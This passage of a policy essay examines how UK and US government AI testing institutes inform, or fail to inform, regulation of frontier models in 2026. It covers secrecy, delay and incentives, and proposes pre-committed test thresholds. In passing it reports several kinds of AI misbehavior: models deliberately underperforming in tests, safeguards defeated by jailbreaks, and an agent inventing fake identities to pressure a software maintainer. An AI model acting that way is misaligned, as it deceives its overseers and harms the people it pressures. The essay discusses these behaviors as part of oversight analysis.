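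Burnham told a parliamentary committee the next day that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would rest on four principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

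It looks like a rapid response to new information, but ministers had announced several of the measures before the letter.

| Measure in the announcement | When the public first heard of it | Would it bind frontier AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| A G20 agreement on AI | by early October | only if countries agree one and write it into law |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | by mid-October | not for building or releasing models |
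| £500 million for AI testing and cyber defense | in the Budget, before the letter | no |
| Cabinet committee on AI | November 30 | no |
| Four principles for the compact | November 30 | no |
| Draft international standards from the institute | November 30 | no, they are for discussion |

Burnham had already promised a "new global code" at his party's conference, as Breese reported on October 8. The cyber bill was public by October 14, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) mentioned it. The letter might therefore have caused only the Cabinet committee, the wording of the principles and the work on standards. Even these may already have been under way, because a government rarely designs a Cabinet committee overnight and Burnham had been talking to the institute in the preceding days.

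Burnham had other reasons to act that week. A cyberattack had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Bank of England had warned about frontier models the week before. The day before the date on the letter, Burnham had asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind how worried they were about the pace of progress. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had described their fears to Parliament in October. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since he took office.

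The attack on the department explains the reviews of government cyber defenses in Burnham's announcement, but it would not by itself have led a prime minister to talk about AI that builds its own successors. His words on that subject follow the letter closely, so the institute probably influenced what he warned about. The company heads could have told him much the same, though, and Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A prime minister may reasonably give more weight to his own officials because they aren't selling a model.

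Burnham also asked the institute to publish the letter on the afternoon he spoke. A document that a government releases alongside an announcement serves partly to justify it. The letter may still be accurate, but outsiders can infer little from its publication about whether it changed the prime minister's mind.

The directors' main sentence would be hard to use in a calculation because "could" is compatible with a probability of 5% or of 60%, and in the earlier worked example those figures would lead to different decisions about whether to pay for more tests. The statement about safety techniques describes an absence of evidence. People who think developers must prove their systems safe will read that as a reason for limits, while those who think governments must prove a danger before restricting anyone can accept the statement without changing their position.

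By December 5, no binding rule on frontier AI had followed. The government is asking companies to be transparent and offering to test their models, as it has since 2023. Its most concrete advice to the public came on December 2, when Narayan suggested that people open a second bank account in case of attacks (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). Less than a week is too short to expect a law, but Burnham said that the world could not wait until the G20 leaders meet in November 2027, and so far he has set no earlier deadline for British developers to act.

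### What secrecy costs in Washington

The problem is different in Washington, where the officials who could act on the US center's findings may be almost the only people who see them. In June 2026 the center was reportedly ordered to stop publishing its model reviews. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. In April the administration had hired a director and fired them within days, and the next director resigned after a few months.

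The center's work can still be useful to the government while it stays secret. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposal to require approval before any advanced model's release as, in effect, formalizing the administration's current approach. If this is right, the center's unpublished work may affect more releases than the UK institute's published work does. Outsiders cannot confirm it, and the official policy is quite different on paper. The June 2 executive order set up a voluntary framework and ruled out mandatory licensing, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

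Mills also reports that the Commerce Department required export licenses for two of Anthropic's model families that month, after researchers found that users could bypass the safeguards. If true, this would be the clearest example in either country of a technical finding leading to a binding decision. But Mills wrote for Auton AI News, a minor website, and a claim this important needs a better source.

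Members of Congress set the center's budget and decide whether to regulate AI, and an unpublished report is useless to them unless somebody briefs them on it. In a letter to Senate leaders in September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups complained that neither lawmakers nor the public had "any meaningful insight" into what the models could do. That is an exaggeration, given what the UK institute and private testers publish, but it more fairly describes what Congress gets from the center it funds.

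The letter also shows how far some advocates have moved. Two years earlier, ARI had helped organize the appeal for the US center, and that appeal mentioned risk only once, in connection with other countries' rules. Now ARI wrote of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and asked for mandatory standards and audits, citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. If the center was not publishing its measurements, they are unlikely to have persuaded ARI.

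The worked example shows another way that a loss of independence reduces the value of information. Suppose political officials suppress half of the same imperfect test's alarms at random and publish clean reports instead. The published results then contain an alarm for 35% of dangerous models instead of 70%, and for 5% of harmless ones instead of 10%.

| Legislator's prior | Value of honest reports | Value if officials suppress half of the alarms |
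|---|---|---|
| 1% (would otherwise leave the model alone) | £488 million | £244 million |
| 4% (would otherwise restrict it) | £552 million | nothing |

An alarm that is reported is as convincing as before, so the legislator at 1% loses only half of the value. The legislator at 4% needed the test for reassurance. An honest clean report would have lowered that legislator's estimate of the danger to about 1.4%, low enough to drop the restriction. A clean report that may hide an alarm lowers it only to about 2.8%, so the legislator keeps the restriction.

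This loss can occur even if officials suppress nothing. A legislator who thinks there is an even chance that the White House would bury every alarm should discount the reports by the same amount whether or not it actually would. An informal reporting line is therefore worse than it may look, because outsiders cannot tell who is allowed to ask for changes.

Partial publication can also mislead. The center's joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared in the summer, after the reported order. If a government publishes its findings on foreign models but withholds those on American ones, readers will know more about the weaknesses of the foreign models, regardless of which are safer.

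There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone else do the same, and companies may share more if they expect confidentiality. But the center could publish its conclusions without the method and let cleared members of Congress read the rest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" rather than evidence. Legislators who receive no reports have to take the testers' work on faith too.

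The need for a public check has grown. In September President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them. The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The audits could supply better information, but how much they help Congress will depend on who may read them.

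### Testing as a substitute for acting

Some critics expected the delay from the start. In October 2023, Rishi Sunak argued that a government could not sensibly write laws for something it did not yet understand. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed that premise the same day in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), saying that researchers had already done a great deal to explain how AI worked and to map its social and ethical risks. He thought a government should first decide which rights and values AI must respect and then require companies to comply, because if it waits to see what they build, it can only react. He cited the European data protection directive of 1995, which contained rules on automated processing, and the laws against discrimination as examples of laws that had not waited.

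This is persuasive for harms that a law can describe without mentioning the technology. It is wrong to refuse someone a loan because of their race, whether a clerk or a computer makes the decision, and no evaluation of a frontier model could change that. Legislators can settle much less by values alone when they need to know whether a model can help a novice recover a virus, or which safeguards would stop it. To prevent that harm, they still need someone to run tests.

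Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer who commented alongside Mittelstadt, doubted that thinking about long-term risks without data would achieve much. He wanted independent researchers to study the failures of systems already on the road, such as robotaxis. Like Sunak, he wanted evidence, but he thought regulation might be necessary to get it if the companies would not share their records.

The complaint became sharper once the tests had produced results. In an early evaluation, the UK institute defeated models' safeguards mostly with jailbreaks that were already public. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* argues that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would be recalled and its successors delayed. The comparison slightly overstates how strict other industries are. It also overlooks that car makers recall cars partly because the law defines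 what a defect is, and Britain has no such definition for an AI model.

In October 2026, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder. A month later, the business committee answered, roughly, that the institute does its own job well but the government has not created the powers that should accompany it. That seems right, since the institute is not at fault for lacking powers that only Parliament can grant.

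The institute probably made the British delay easier to defend without being its main cause. Sunak did offer testing as an alternative to early rules, but his successors promised a law while the institute was running, did not introduce one, and gave reasons unrelated to testing. The United States spends far less on its center and has no federal frontier AI law either, though California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The amount a government spends on testing is therefore a poor guide to whether it regulates. Unlike the tobacco companies, which called for research in order to stall, the British government paid for research that has given its opponents better arguments for a law.

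Defenders of delay reply that rules written in ignorance also do harm, and recent results support them. If a law passed in April 2026 had exempted models from safeguards because none could finish the institute's simulated attack on industrial controls, it would have been wrong within weeks. Copyright law, in Narayan's account, may discourage companies from training models in Britain, but it was not designed to make AI safe and does nothing about models from elsewhere. When the picture agency Getty sued the developer Stability AI in Britain, it had to drop its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training had taken place there.

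Waiting also has a cost, which recurs each year. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a rule passed today has a 25% chance of containing a flaw that would cost the country £2 billion, and that a year of testing would reveal the flaw. Waiting a year then saves £500 million on average, which justifies the wait if going without a rule does £300 million of damage a year. A second year would cost another £300 million and save nothing, because the government would already have learned what it needed to know. Waiting can therefore be right in 2023 and wrong in 2026, but Sunak's argument for it did not say when it should end.

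The argument that the government knew too little to legislate also applies to only some rules. Among the committee's ten gaps, thresholds for acceptable risk and controls on a company's internal use of models require a lot of technical knowledge. Rules on access to models, incident reporting and whistleblower protection require much less, so Britain could have passed them in 2024 without waiting for tests. The charge of delay is hardest to answer for these rules, because the lack of a law kept the government from learning more.

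### Whether an institute gains from alarm

An institute that exists to study a danger may lose money if the danger turns out to be small, so its directors have a reason to stress bad news, even if they honestly believe it. The UK institute's history partly fits this suspicion. It received an extra £120 million after the incidents of summer 2026, and the Budget then allocated £500 million to a group of programs that includes frontier AI testing, though the two sums may overlap. After the November letter, Burnham also gave it the job of drafting international standards and offered its expertise to other countries.

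The same sequence would have occurred if the danger had really grown and the directors had reported it accurately. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at what the institute does when the news is reassuring or embarrassing.

The institute has published reassuring results, for instance on political research with chatbots and on whether models deliberately do badly in tests. Its estimate of how far open models trail closed ones was close to that of Lyptus Research, which has no stake in the institute's budget. The institute also called itself "highly uncertain" in a letter to the prime minister, which it probably would not have done if it were set on raising alarm.

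The July 2026 incident in AISI's own tests is more ambiguous evidence. AISI disclosed it on August 4, a week after discovering it. The disclosure could have hurt AISI's reputation, but it also showed that the models were dangerous, which helps the case for studying them. AISI's account of the failures in its own setup is a better sign of honesty, because it made the event look less like pure misbehavior by the models.

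Bias is more likely to enter through the choice of what to test and publish than through false numbers. If an institute runs 50 tests, gets 15 alarming results, and publishes all 15 but only five of the others, 75% of its published findings will be alarming, although the true share is 30%. This can happen even if every report is flawless. Outsiders can detect it only if they know how many tests the institute ran, and neither government publishes all of its results.

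Government testers also face pressure to go easy on developers. The UK institute needs companies' permission to test their models, so it has a reason not to embarrass them, and its specialists may one day want jobs there. In September 2026 Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers about a related conflict of interest involving Matt Clifford, who helped set up the British effort in 2023. He was keeping his post as chair of ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a senior job at Anthropic. She asked how the government had assessed that conflict, and whether it would ever judge one too serious to manage by having the person step aside from certain decisions. In the United States the pressure may come from a White House that favors light regulation. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer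 does not expect the center's findings to hurt it.

These pressures partly offset each other, and nobody has measured which is stronger. The accusation that the UK institute inflates risks to protect its budget is plausible, but the public evidence for it is weak. Ministers could make it less plausible by fixing the budget for several years, so that a frightening result brings no extra money. They did that in 2025 but added to the budget a year later.

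### Deciding before the results arrive

If ministers say only afterward what a result meant, anyone can claim it supported what they wanted to do. Drug trial researchers deal with this problem by stating in advance what they will measure and what would count as success. A government could do the same for its decisions.

Suppose ministers announced that if a model completed the institute's simulated attack on a company in at least three of ten attempts, its developer would have to show that its safeguards blocked such attacks before releasing it. The rule would be usable, but ten attempts are too few. A model that succeeds 15% of the time would trigger the rule by chance in about 18% of tests, and one that succeeds half the time would fail to trigger it in about 5%. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 30, both errors almost disappear. Writing the rule before testing forces the government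 to notice this problem while it can still pay for more attempts.

Three bills in Congress would connect tests to such a power. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None had passed by December 4. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government testers inside the companies, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of hacking task that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 14-fold in that time. A law should therefore fix the procedure and let the regulator update the thresholds, provided it does so before each round of tests.

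Ministers who don't want a binding threshold could still write down, before each major test, what they would do without the result. An auditor could later compare this with what they did. If the UK institute costs £90 million a year and improves one decision that year, the improvement has to be worth at least £90 million to justify the cost. The auditor should also ask what ministers would have done if the result had been different. A test that found no problem was still worth paying for if a bad result would have stopped a release, but not if ministers would have ignored the result either way.

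No list of thresholds would have included an agent inventing fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. A government can instead commit to responding to surprises by a deadline. If the law gave ministers 30 days to tell Parliament how they would respond to any written warning from the institute's directors, Burnham would have to answer the November letter by December 29. He could still decide to do nothing, but he would have to say so and give his reasons.

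The rule also has to cover what happens when a developer refuses a test. Otherwise a developer that expects its model to fail has a good reason to withhold it from testers, and ministers will have the least information about the most worrying models.
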